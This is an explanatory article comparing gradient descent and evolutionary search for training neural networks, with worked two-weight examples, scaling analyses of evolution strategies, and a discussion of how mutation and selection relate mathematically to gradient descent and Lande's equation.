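# Gradient descent and evolutionary search compared: efficiency, scaling and the analogy with natural selection

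## How gradient descent and evolutionary search each change a neural network

Gradient descent and evolutionary search are two ways of training an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). Training is the search for weights that make the network good at a task. Gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would improve the network, and how strongly, then adjusts all the weights at once. Evolutionary search changes weights at random, measures how well the altered networks perform, and keeps or favours the changes that did well.

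Developers train almost all of today's large neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, by gradient descent. Evolutionary search dates back to the 1960s and takes its basic procedure from natural selection. Researchers still use it where a gradient does not exist or is awkward to compute. People disagree about how much it matters that living things arose through mutation and selection, while neural networks arose mostly through gradient descent.

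### Weights, scores and credit

A typical network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the previous layer by the weights on the connections, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the total, and sends the result to the next layer. The number of weights, d, is 2 in the example further down and can reach hundreds of billions in large language models.

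Both methods train a network using a score that measures its performance. In work on gradient descent, the score is usually called the loss, and it falls as performance improves. A common choice is the squared error, which is the square of the gap between the network's output and the correct answer. In work on evolutionary methods, the score is called the fitness, and it rises as performance improves. A minus sign turns one into the other, so lowering a loss and raising a fitness are the same task. Evolutionary methods need only the score itself, while gradient descent also needs the slopes, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The list of all d slopes is called the gradient.

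When a whole network receives a single score, it is unclear which weights contributed to a good result. This is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky set out in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* in 1961. A chess program makes a vast number of internal decisions but gets only one clear result, a win or a loss. Minsky imagined a million decisions and asked whether each could receive a millionth of the credit. He answered that this works only where the decisions contribute more or less independently, and that machines that work this way are weak problem-solvers.

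Minsky's cautionary example was close to an evolutionary method. A researcher named Friedberg built a system that generated random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. Whenever a program worked, the system raised the chance that its instructions would appear again in the same positions. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that a working program owes its success to groups of instructions acting together, so rewarding instructions one by one misplaces the credit. Changing one instruction at a time also made the steps too small, because most small changes to a program either do nothing or alter its performance drastically.

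The remedy Minsky favoured was to break a task into subgoals and reward each of them. Neural networks later got a different one, backpropagation, which assigns credit by calculus. Its best-known early presentation is by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, who noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently discovered variants. The algorithm first runs the network forwards to get an output. It then works backwards from the error, layer by layer, using the chain rule (the rule for finding the slope of one function nested inside another), until it has a slope for every weight. Gradient descent uses those slopes in a simple update:

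new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The "hidden" units between input and output were hard to train because nothing in the task specifies what they should do. In one experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues had a network judge whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input carries any evidence about symmetry, so the network needs hidden units. Starting from small random weights, it learned the task with only two hidden units after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible inputs. A second network learned 100 of 104 facts about two family trees and then answered the remaining four correctly.

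### One small network, trained both ways

Suppose a network has one input x and two weights in a chain, so that its output is w1·w2·x. If w1 = 1, w2 = 2 and x = 1, the output is 2. If the correct answer is 3, the squared-error loss is (2 − 3)² = 1.

Backpropagation starts at the output, where the slope of the loss is 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. The output is w2 times an intermediate value, w1·x, which equals 1, so the slope for w2 is −2 × 1 = −2. Because w2 is 2, a rise in the intermediate value moves the output twice as far, so the slope for the intermediate value is −2 × 2 = −4. Since x is 1, the slope for w1 is also −4. Both slopes are negative, so gradient descent raises both weights, w1 by twice as much as w2. With a step size of 0.05, w1 becomes 1.2 and w2 becomes 2.1.

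The simplest evolutionary search copies the weights, adds a random change (a mutation), runs the altered network and keeps the change only if the loss falls. Suppose the first mutation lowers w1 by 0.1 and raises w2 by 0.1, and the loss rises. The search discards that copy. If the second mutation raises w1 by 0.1, leaves w2 alone and reduces the loss, the search keeps the new weights and applies the next mutation to them.

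| Change to (w1, w2) | New weights | Output | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | Starting point |
| Gradient step (+0.2, +0.1) | 1.2, 2.1 | 2.52 | about 0.23 | Taken without a trial |
| Mutation (−0.1, +0.1) | 0.9, 2.1 | 1.89 | about 1.23 | Rejected |
| Mutation (+0.1, 0) | 1.1, 2 | 2.2 | 0.64 | Kept |

Part of the gradient's advantage in the table comes from its longer step. A mutation of the same length that raised only w1 would have reduced the loss to about 0.31, close to the gradient step's result.

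In the rejected mutation, raising w2 would have cut the loss to 0.81 on its own, but lowering w1 was harmful. The search used only the combined score of 1.23, so it rejected both changes. This is the credit assignment problem in its simplest form. The gradient separates the two effects, giving a slope for each weight. Multiplying each slope by the proposed change and adding the results predicts that the first mutation will raise the loss by 0.2 and that the second will lower it by 0.4. The actual figures are 0.23 and 0.36. The gradient therefore makes it possible to sort good small changes from bad ones without running any of the altered networks.

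Gradient descent cannot move from a point where the gradient is zero. If both weights start at 0, the loss is 9 and both slopes are zero, because changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0. A mutation that raises both weights by 0.1 lowers the loss to about 8.94, and evolutionary search can continue from there. In practice, starting from random weights avoids this particular problem.

### Three evolutionary families

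Practical evolutionary methods score many altered copies of the network before each update. The number of copies is the population size, N. Different families of methods do different things with the copies after scoring.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of separate networks. *The Basics*, a chapter of a textbook on neuroevolution, credits John Holland with introducing such algorithms in the 1970s. The better-scoring networks become parents. The algorithm may take the top fraction of the population, or draw small groups at random and pick the best of each. Children inherit their parents' weights with small random changes, and sometimes the algorithm mixes the weights of two parents (crossover). The children then replace some or all of the old population. In the example above, the copy with a loss of 0.64 would become a parent, and the copy with a loss of 1.23 probably would not.

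Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, trace evolution strategies (ES) to Germany in the 1960s. Students at the Technical University of Berlin were looking for body shapes with low drag, and could score a shape only by testing it in a wind tunnel. According to an unsigned history, *What's an Evolution Strategy (ES)?*, they first tried adjusting one coordinate at a time and following simple estimates of the gradient, but neither worked. One of them, Ingo Rechenberg, then proposed random changes to the shape, modelled on mutation, and described the approach in a 1965 report.

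Early evolution strategies generated each new batch of candidates from the best of the previous batch. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used the form now common for neural networks to train networks to play video games and control simulated robots. This method keeps a single set of weights, makes N copies with random noise added to every weight, scores the copies, and moves the original by a score-weighted average of the noise. It then discards the copies, but every copy contributes to the update, and one that scored badly moves the weights in the direction opposite to its noise.

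If each score is the improvement over the starting network, this rule correctly raises w1 but wrongly lowers w2 when applied to the two mutations above. Two copies are too few for a reliable average, even with only two weights. Minsky described much the same idea in 1961 for a machine whose inner workings nobody can differentiate. His method was to jitter every input at once and correlate each jitter with the output.

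Some evolution strategies also adapt the noise. The best known, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation), uses the most successful candidates from each round to decide which directions to explore more widely in the next. *The Basics* recommends it for networks with up to about a thousand weights, or about ten thousand if the user can wait longer.

Neuroevolution is the use of evolutionary methods on neural networks, and the third family uses them to change a network's structure as well as its weights. The standard example is NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), published by Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen in 2002. NEAT starts with very small networks and lets mutations add units and connections. It groups similar networks into species, so that a new structure at first competes mainly with similar ones and has time to improve. Trial and selection suit this problem because a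 connection either exists or does not, which leaves no slope to follow from one structure to another.

Gradient methods can also handle scores that have no slopes. In reinforcement learning, a network acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a reward. No known formula links the weights to the reward, so backpropagation cannot run from the reward back to the weights. A policy-gradient method instead samples actions at random, scores the results, and backpropagates through the network to make the rewarded actions more likely. Salimans and colleagues point out that policy gradients add noise to the actions, whereas ES adds it to the weights. Because policy gradients also rely partly on trial and error, beating them is easier for an evolutionary method than beating backpropagation on a task with known answers. Much of the experimental literature makes only the easier comparison.

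### What "blind" means

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell named the general pattern behind evolutionary search "blind variation and selective retention". A process produces variants, a test selects a few of them, and the next round builds on those. Campbell applied the pattern to creative thought and called it fundamental "to all genuine increases in knowledge", in a passage quoted in *Without Miracles*, a book on selection as an explanation of knowledge.

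Later work extended the pattern beyond living things and minds. In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell (2003) used the example of a growing crystal. Molecules in a solution move independently of the crystal's shape, and those that happen to land in the right position stick. Bickhard and Campbell also argued that whenever a process reliably fits some requirement, either selection or luck must explain it. They did not count guidance as a third possibility, because the guidance must itself have come from earlier selection or luck.

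Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell gave examples of "blind" variation and suggested criteria for it, but never defined it precisely or required the variations to be random. Campbell later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", but the new term did not catch on.

In *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner (2009) separated several meanings of "blind" that the debate had confused. Biologists call mutation undirected, meaning that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. Some mutations are still more likely than others, since some parts of a genome mutate faster. "Unjustified" is a weaker condition, which requires only that nobody knows in advance whether the new variant will prove worthwhile. An educated guess is directed, because its maker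 aims at a solution, but it is still unjustified, because it may turn out wrong.

Kronfeldner was writing about how scientists form hypotheses, but the distinction also applies to training neural networks. A training method can be blind because it lacks foresight about where a change will eventually lead, or because it lacks local directional information about which small changes would improve the current network. Random mutation is blind in both senses.

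Gradient descent uses the slopes, −4 and −2 in the example, to set the direction of a change before trying it, but these slopes describe the loss only near the current weights. With a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the same slopes would have sent both weights to 3, the output to 9 and the loss from 1 to 36. Local slopes also don't reveal whether a much better solution lies elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, a point from which every small change makes things worse although better solutions exist further away. They rarely saw this in practice, and only in networks with barely enough connections for the task.

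CMA-ES falls somewhere in between. Its mutations favour directions that helped in earlier rounds, but it has to test each new mutation to find out whether it helps now. Kronfeldner makes a similar distinction in biology, between variation biased by past selection and variation directly influenced by what is useful now.

Two writers can therefore agree on the facts even if one calls gradient descent blind, like evolution, and the other denies it. They may still disagree about which sense of "blind" matters.

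Two questions remain. The first is how large the gap in sample efficiency is, meaning how many more trials or how much more data evolutionary search needs to match the performance of gradient descent. An example with two weights is a poor guide to networks with billions, and the answer may differ between pretraining, which starts from random weights and a large dataset, and fine-tuning, which adjusts an already capable network to a narrower task. The second is whether the gap is only a matter of speed, or whether having a gradient makes training a neural network a different kind of process from natural selection.

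## What a gradient costs to compute and what it costs to estimate by trial

Each update by gradient descent needs d slopes, one for each weight in the network. A developer can calculate them by backpropagation, or estimate them by changing the weights and running the network again. Backpropagation takes about as much computation as three runs of the network, however many weights it has. Estimating the slopes by trial can take as many as d runs, and this difference is the main source of the gap in sample efficiency between gradient descent and evolutionary search.

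### Calculating every slope at once

The simplest way to estimate a gradient by trial is to change one weight slightly, run the network again, and divide the change in the loss by the change in the weight. The two-weight network in the previous section starts at w1 = 1 and w2 = 2 with a loss of 1. Raising w1 by 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.64, which gives a slope of −3.6. Raising w2 by 0.1 instead reduces it to 0.81, which gives a slope of −1.9. The true slopes are −4 and −2, and smaller changes would give closer estimates. This took three runs of the network (forward passes), one for the starting loss and one for each weight. A network with d weights needs d + 1 forward passes, so one with a billion weights needs a billion and one for a single update.

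Backpropagation takes less computation than testing weights one at a time because it reuses its own results. In the example, every weight before w2 would reuse the slope of −4 already found for the intermediate value, however many such weights there were. A forward pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. A backward pass takes about twice that, because for each weight the algorithm computes the weight's own slope and also passes a slope back to the unit before it. The complete gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes. This saves nothing for the two-weight network, but for a billion weights, testing them one at a time takes more than 300 million times as much computation.

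The same saving in computation is available well beyond neural networks. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, stated that computing the whole gradient of any function built from differentiable steps takes at most four times as much computation as evaluating the function. *An Accelerated Directional Derivative Method for Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2018) puts the additional computation at no more than five times that of evaluating the function. For networks that play games, Salimans and colleagues estimated that leaving out backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation per episode, which means an episode with backpropagation takes about three times as much computation as one without it.

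There are still some reasons to use methods that need only function values, although Nesterov wrote that this technique, which dates from the early 1980s, seemed to destroy the last arguments for them. A model may exist only as old software that outputs a value and is too expensive to rewrite. Backpropagation also has to store every intermediate result of the forward pass, which can take more memory than the machine has.

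### Estimating slopes from scores

Evolution strategies change all the weights at once. To see why this gives any information about slopes, start with a blurred version of the loss. Let L(w) be the loss at weights w. Let u be a list of d independent random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and let σ set the size of the perturbation. The blurred loss is the average loss over a cloud of nearby networks:

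blurred loss at w = average over u of L(w + σu)

The blurred loss is smooth even where L has jumps. Its slopes come from a change of variable that Nesterov sets out. Call each point in the cloud y, so that y = w + σu. Moving the centre of the cloud, w, does not alter the loss at any fixed point y. It only alters how often the cloud includes that point. For a normal distribution, moving w slightly changes the frequency of y at a relative rate of (y − w)/σ², which is u/σ. So:

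gradient of the blurred loss = average over u of L(w + σu) × u/σ

The right-hand side contains losses and random numbers but no slopes. ES estimates it by averaging over N perturbed copies instead of all possible ones.

Because u averages to zero, subtracting the same number from every loss leaves the average unchanged, but it makes individual estimates much less erratic. Salimans and colleagues go further and score perturbations in mirrored pairs, once with +u and once with −u. Each pair gives this estimate:

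[L(w + σu) − L(w − σu)] / 2σ × u

The part before the final u is approximately the slope of the loss in the direction u, so the estimate is roughly that slope multiplied by u.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the random numbers are u = (1, −1). One copy of the two-weight network has weights (1.1, 1.9) and a loss of about 0.83. Its mirror image has weights (0.9, 2.1) and a loss of about 1.23. The slope along u is about −2.0, so the estimated gradient is (−2.0, +2.0). The true gradient is (−4, −2). The estimate has the wrong sign for w2 because the test measured only the combined effect of raising one weight and lowering the other.

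| Mirrored pair | Loss with plus | Loss with minus | Estimated slopes for w1 and w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 × (1, −1) | 0.828 | 1.232 | −2.02, +2.02 |
| ±0.1 × (1, 1) | 0.476 | 1.664 | −5.94, −5.94 |
| Average of both pairs | | | −3.98, −1.96 |
| True gradient | | | −4, −2 |

Following the poor estimate still reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the loss falls from 1 to about 0.83, compared with about 0.23 using the true gradient. When the perturbation is small, the update from a mirrored pair cannot point uphill, because if the loss rises along u, the update goes the other way. However, most of the movement may be in a direction that doesn't reduce the loss. Adding a second pair at right angles to the first almost recovers the gradient, because two directions cover two dimensions. In d dimensions, this takes about d directions.

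The previous section described a starting point where both weights are 0 and gradient descent is stuck, although a lucky mutation can escape. Mirrored pairs get stuck there too. Reversing the signs of both weights leaves their product unchanged, so the two copies always have the same loss and the estimate is always zero.

### Signal along the gradient, noise across it

When a model has more weights than the number of perturbations tried, most of an ES update is random movement. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much by splitting the update into a part along the gradient (signal) and a part at right angles to it (noise). Its analysis covers a common form of ES that standardises the scores by subtracting the population's average and dividing by its spread.

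Each perturbation u has one component along the gradient, typically about 1 in size, and d − 1 components across it, with a combined length of about √(d − 1). If the landscape near the current weights is a straight slope, a copy's standardised score equals its component along the gradient. ES multiplies each perturbation by its score and averages the results:

- Along the gradient, each copy contributes its component multiplied by itself. This is never negative and averages 1, so the signal is the same size for any N.
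- Across the gradient, each copy contributes a long vector in a random direction. These vectors partly cancel, which leaves a length of about √((d − 1)/N).

The ratio of noise to signal is therefore about √(d/N), which is about 5,800 for a billion weights and a population of 30. The cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient is then about 0.00017, so the update is about a hundredth of a degree from perpendicular to the gradient.

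| Weights (d) | Alignment, N = 30 | Alignment, N = 1,000 | Alignment, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.71 | almost 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0055 | 0.032 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00017 | 0.001 | 0.032 |

Real scores are less informative than this, because some of the differences between copies come from other sources, such as curvature or luck. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, included this in their formula for the share of a step's squared length that lies along the gradient:

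share = (1 + (N + 1)s) / (d + (N + 1)s)

Here s is the fraction of the variation in scores that the gradient explains. If s is 1, the share is 32 in four billion for a population of 30 and four billion weights. If s is 0, the share is 1/d, the same as for a direction picked at random.

Repeating the update improves the ratio of signal to noise. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the signal grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, while the noise accumulates as a random walk and grows only with √T. After 300 steps, the ratio of noise to signal is about 17 times lower than after one. Even then, with a billion weights and a population of 30, the weights move more than 300 units sideways for each unit of progress. Whether this sideways movement does any harm depends on the shape of the loss.

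### How the cost grows with the number of weights

Mathematicians have mostly studied how much computation this takes for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate local minima to get stuck in. Nesterov proved that random search of this kind usually needs at most d times as many steps as the standard gradient method, and the journal version, by Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), states the same bound. The factor of d comes from the length of the gradient estimate. For very small perturbations, the estimate's squared length can average d + 4 times that of the true gradient, and nearly all the excess is noise. The search therefore has to take steps about d times shorter to avoid overshooting.

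*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) covers the case closest to machine learning, where each step uses a fresh random example from the data. To get within ε of the lowest possible loss, a gradient method needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². A method that gets two scores per example instead of a gradient needs a number proportional to d/ε², where d is the number of parameters. Both scores must come from the same example so that differences between easy and hard examples cancel out. A method that gets only one score per example can need a number proportional to d²/ε².

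Duchi and colleagues also proved that no method using paired scores can improve on d/ε² by more than a constant factor on the hardest problems. Their proof uses functions in which each of the d slopes has a hidden sign. Optimising these functions well requires finding most of the signs, but noisy scores give only a little information about each one.

A larger population doesn't remove this limit. Scoring m perturbations per step reduces the number of steps by a factor of m, until m reaches about d and each step is as good as a gradient step. The total number of trials stays the same, but the search takes less time if the trials can run in parallel.

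The worst-case bound assumes that all d directions matter about equally. Under that assumption, if gradient descent needs 1,000 steps to train a network with a billion weights, ES could need up to a trillion, which would rule it out for large networks. In a neural network, however, many directions may hardly matter. The number that do matter is the effective dimension of the task.

Low alignment between the update and the gradient does not prove that learning is slow. Salimans and colleagues illustrated this with a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Suppose a developer feeds in every input twice, giving each copy its own weight. The model now has twice as many weights, but the task is no harder, because only the sum of each pair of weights affects the prediction. ES makes exactly the same progress as before, provided the developer halves the step size and the variance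 of the noise. (Salimans and colleagues refer to halving the standard deviation, but an exact match requires halving the variance.) But the alignment falls by a factor of about 1.4, because half the directions in the larger model don't affect the prediction, and the update's components in those directions are only noise.

Curvature makes the argument more general. On a straight slope, moving sideways costs nothing. Where the loss curves upwards, random movement in a direction raises it by half the curvature times the squared distance moved. Adding this up over all directions, Dailey and colleagues found that noise costs an ES step about:

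(step size)² × (sum of the curvatures in all directions) / 2N

A flat direction adds nothing to the sum. If a network has a billion weights but its loss curves in only 1,000 directions, the penalty is the same as for a network with 1,000 weights and the same curvatures. Dailey and colleagues use this result to explain how a population of 30 can be enough to fine-tune a language model. They measure effective dimension as the square of the summed curvatures divided by the sum of their squares. If the curved directions all curve equally, this equals the number of curved directions.

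Finding the effective dimension of a real network is harder. Hoy and colleagues estimated how many directions behave as flat by measuring how far the weights of two language models drifted during ES fine-tuning. They got 96% of all directions in one model and 102% in the other, so nearly all directions are flat to within the accuracy of the method. This is consistent with a very low effective dimension but does not establish one, because the first model has about four billion weights, and 4% of that is 160 million.

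A low effective dimension narrows the efficiency gap between evolutionary search and gradient descent, but gradient descent remains more efficient. Backpropagation takes as much compute as three forward passes whether the effective dimension is ten or ten million, and it adds no noise in the flat directions.

### Where the gradient stops in reinforcement learning

All of this assumes that backpropagation can run from the loss back to the weights. In reinforcement learning, it can run only from the actions, or their probabilities, back to the weights, and the algorithm must learn by trial how an action affects the reward. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell therefore describe policy-gradient methods as combining gradient calculation with trial and error in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (2019).

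The two-weight network shows why the combination can work well. Suppose its output, 2, is an action, and the environment returns the squared distance from 3 without revealing the 3. A method that perturbs the action tries 2.1 and 1.9, receives losses of 0.81 and 1.21, and calculates that the slope at the output is −2. Backpropagation then uses that slope to compute the correct gradient, (−4, −2), without further trials. The method has to perturb only the output, while ES has to perturb both weights. If the network had a million weights and one output, the method would still perturb one number, while ES would perturb a million.

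Vemula and colleagues proved a version of this for one-step tasks with a single output. In their analysis, the number of trials needed when perturbing the weights grows with the square of the number of weights, while the number needed when perturbing the action does not depend on how many weights there are.

The first experiment used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The network had 21,840 weights and chose one of ten digits, receiving a reward of +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one instead of being shown the correct answers. A policy-gradient method, which perturbs the network's actions, learned faster than a method that perturbed its weights. Ordinary gradient descent with the correct answers was the benchmark. The second experiment involved predicting numbers from artificial data. As the number of inputs increased, perturbing the weights became less efficient, but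 perturbing the actions did not. Action perturbation came between weight perturbation and full gradient descent, as expected for a method that can compute part of the gradient.

ES has an advantage over policy-gradient methods when episodes are long. A basic policy-gradient method multiplies the total reward by a sum of terms, one per action, each showing how to change the weights to make that action more likely. An action that had no effect on the outcome therefore receives the same credit as one that decided it. Salimans and colleagues point out that if the terms are roughly uncorrelated, the variance of the estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions, T. ES draws its noise once and keeps it for the whole episode, so the corresponding part of its variance grows with the number of weights and does not depend on T.

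Policy-gradient methods can reduce the problem by giving later rewards less weight (discounting), or by subtracting a learned prediction of future reward (a value function) so that each action gets credit mainly for its own effects. Both techniques can bias the estimate when actions have lasting consequences. Salimans and colleagues conclude that ES is most attractive when episodes are long, the effects of actions persist and no good value function is available.

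Vemula and colleagues put limits on the number of trials for multi-step tasks. Let p be the number of values that make up each action, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the target for the squared length of the gradient, which is zero at a point where training can stop. Under their assumptions:

| Method | Trials needed, at most in proportion to | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbing the weights | d²/ε³ | Number of weights |
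| Perturbing the actions | p²H⁴/ε⁴ | Size of the action and length of the episode |

Ignoring ε and the constants, perturbing the weights has the smaller upper bound when d is less than about p × H², which is 10,000 weights for a single-valued action and 100 steps. This is only a rough guide, since either method may do better than its bound in practice.

Their experiments used two simulated robots, a swimmer and a running "half-cheetah", and gave both methods the same number of samples at each episode length. As predicted, perturbing the actions worked better in short episodes, and perturbing the weights worked clearly better in longer ones, up to the 200 steps tested. However, the controllers were linear, with very few weights, which suits weight perturbation, and the action-perturbing method was a simple one without a value function. The results support the role of episode length, but they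 don't show that ES would beat a well-tuned policy-gradient method on a large network.

### How small the perturbations must be

A larger population reduces the noise in an ES update, but it cannot correct a second kind of error. ES estimates the gradient of the blurred loss, and blurring can change the slopes. For the two-weight network, the average over all possible perturbations has an exact formula:

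blurred loss = (w1² + σ²)(w2² + σ²) − 6·w1·w2 + 9

At the starting weights, its slopes are −4 + 2σ² for w1 and −2 + 4σ² for w2. With σ = 0.1 they are −3.98 and −1.96, close to the true values of −4 and −2. With σ = 1 they are −2 and +2, so ES would lower w2 when it should raise it, even with an infinite population.

In this example, the error in each slope comes from blurring the other weight. In a network with d weights, blurring any of the other d − 1 weights can add to the error in a slope. The perturbations also get longer as d grows, because a random vector with d components of size σ has a length of about σ√d. A value of σ that produces a small perturbation in a small network can produce a very large one in a big network.

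Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, worked out how quickly σ has to shrink. Their theorems cover losses that are smooth in some region around the current weights, though they may have jumps elsewhere, and that do not grow too fast far away. The gradient's length must also stay bounded as d increases. There are three cases:

- If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, the average ES update converges to the true gradient. When the gradient changes smoothly, the theorem bounds the error in proportion to σ√d.
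- If σ shrinks exactly in proportion to 1/√d, the update settles down but may differ from the gradient. The effects of ordinary curvature cancel, because each perturbation is as likely as its mirror image. Higher-order effects, such as the rate at which the curvature itself changes, can remain.
- If σ shrinks more slowly, or stays fixed, there are smooth functions for which the update grows without limit as d increases.

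Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, a form of ES that saves computation by building each perturbation of a weight matrix from two much smaller matrices. They proved that its updates also converge to the gradient as d grows, even with the simplest such perturbations, but under stricter conditions. In some wide networks, σ has to shrink faster than d^(−3/4).

These theorems describe the average over infinitely many perturbations, so an update estimated from a finite number still has sampling noise. With a billion weights and 30 copies, the alignment of a single update is at best about 0.00017, however small σ is. The theorems also describe what happens as d increases, which makes them hard to apply to a single network. Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights using σ = 0.001, which is about 84 times 1/√d. Whether that is too large depends on how sharply the model's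 loss curves.

There is also a limit in the other direction. Dailey and colleagues found that the accuracy of a language model fluctuates erratically as the weights change by tiny amounts. They treated these fluctuations as random noise in the scores. If σ is too small, the noise hides the differences between good and bad directions. If it is too large, curvature does. In their model, the best value satisfies:

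σ⁴ = 2 × (variance of the noise in the scores) / (sum of the squared curvatures)

Smaller perturbations therefore require more accurate scores. Because σ appears to the fourth power, the noise variance must fall to a sixteenth to halve the best σ. If the noise averages out over independent test questions, each copy must be tested on 16 times as many questions.

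## When mutation and selection follow the gradient mathematically

Evolution strategies are designed to estimate a gradient. The simplest evolutionary search keeps or rejects one mutation at a time without estimating a gradient, but its average path still follows the gradient if the mutations are small enough. Physicists and biologists have derived several versions of this result, and some conclude that natural selection and gradient descent are forms of the same process. The mathematics is sound, but its assumptions leave out much of what separates the two methods in practice.

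### Keeping or rejecting small mutations

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a search that works on one network at a time. Each trial adds to every weight a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then measures the new loss. If the loss has not risen, the search keeps the mutation. If the loss has risen by δ, the search keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βδ) and otherwise returns to the old weights. β sets how strict the selection is. When β is 0, the search keeps every mutation, and when β is infinite, it rejects every harmful one. Physicists have used this acceptance rule since the 1950s to simulate particles jostled by heat.

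The proof pairs each mutation with its mirror image:

1. Over a very short distance the loss is a straight slope. If a mutation lowers the loss by δ, its mirror image raises it by δ. The two are equally likely.
2. The search always keeps the helpful mutation. It keeps the harmful one with probability e^(−βδ), which is about 1 − βδ when βδ is small. If it always kept both, they would cancel on average. The shortfall leaves an average movement of βδ/2 times the helpful mutation.
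3. The improvement δ is itself a sum of each weight's slope times its change. Averaged over all mutations, the products of changes to different weights cancel, and each weight keeps only the term for its own slope, multiplied by σ².

The result is:

average change per trial = −(βσ²/2) × gradient

This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus white noise. The noise moves each weight randomly with a variance of about σ² per trial, and is unrelated from one trial to the next. For the two-weight network, whose gradient is (−4, −2), setting σ to 0.01 and β to 1 gives an average change of (0.0002, 0.0001) per trial. This change is in the right direction, but the typical random movement in each weight is 0.01, which is 50 to 100 times larger.

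Step 2 fails when β is infinite, so Whitelam and colleagues derived that case separately:

average change per trial = −(σ/√(2π)) × gradient / (length of gradient)

When selection keeps every mutation that helps and rejects the rest, the average step is about 0.4σ long however steep the slope is, because about half of all tiny mutations help on any slope.

Whitelam and colleagues then tested the formulas on small networks. In the first test, a network with 90 weights learned one cycle of a sine wave from 1,000 points, with β infinite. Single runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights. In a deeper network with 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs had almost the same weights as the network trained by gradient descent. When mutations were 1,000 times larger, the results no longer matched.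 With β set to 1,000, which allows some harmful mutations, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs still resembled it.

The first test used ten mutation trials for each gradient step, but evolution may need more than ten times as many steps as gradient descent, because Whitelam and colleagues chose the gradient step size arbitrarily and a step ten times longer gave the same results. When they compared all 90 weights, gradient descent had taken a million of the shorter steps and each evolutionary run had made ten million trials. They averaged 1,000 of these runs, which took ten billion trials in total.

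The claim about averages also needs a qualification, because the slope at the average position of many runs equals the average of their slopes only if the loss is quadratic or the runs stay close together. Suppose many runs of the two-weight network start with both weights at 0 and β infinite. About half will drift towards solutions with two positive weights, and the rest towards solutions with two negative weights. The individual runs solve the task, but their average stays at (0, 0), where the loss is 9 and gradient descent would be stuck.

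Whitelam and colleagues were more hopeful because the runs vary. If the average loss matches that of gradient descent, some runs must have a lower loss, so a method that repeatedly copies the best runs might compete with gradient descent. That is possible, but the method would also need compute for all the other runs.

### Lande's equation and the direction of variation

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls this result "scientifically inert" for evolutionary biologists, because its acceptance rule comes from physics and not from population genetics. Biologists have had a gradient equation of their own since the 1970s, when Russell Lande described how selection changes the average traits of a population over one generation:

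change in mean traits = G × selection gradient

The selection gradient is a list of slopes, one for each trait, showing how the logarithm of the population's mean fitness changes as that trait's average increases. G is a table of genetic variances, which measure how much heritable variation each trait has, and covariances, which measure how far genes that increase one trait also tend to increase another.

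Suppose leg length and arm length each have a genetic variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 0.8. Selection favours longer legs with a slope of 1 and shorter arms with a slope of −0.5.

| Trait | Direct effect of selection | Effect through the other trait | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg length | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Arm length | 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | +0.3 |

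Arms get longer even though selection favours shorter ones, because most of the genes that lengthen legs also lengthen arms. With a covariance of 0.5 the arms would stay the same length, and with no covariance they would shrink by 0.5. The population still moves uphill overall, but in a direction 53 degrees away from the gradient. Multiplying each change by its slope and adding the results gives a predicted gain of 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45.

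*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) interprets Lande's equation as gradient ascent with an unusual measure of distance. The steepest direction depends on how one measures distance. In the example, the population's variance is nine times as large in the direction where both limbs lengthen as in the direction where one lengthens and the other shortens. If a step counts as shorter in directions with more variation, then (0.6, 0.3) is the steepest way up. Plain gradient descent measures distance the same way for every weight.

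The slopes come from mean fitness, so each one is an average over the whole population. Grimmer points out that when traits follow a normal distribution, this averaging smooths the fitness landscape in the same way as the random perturbations in evolution strategies. The population therefore climbs a smoothed landscape, where small bumps narrower than the population's spread largely disappear.

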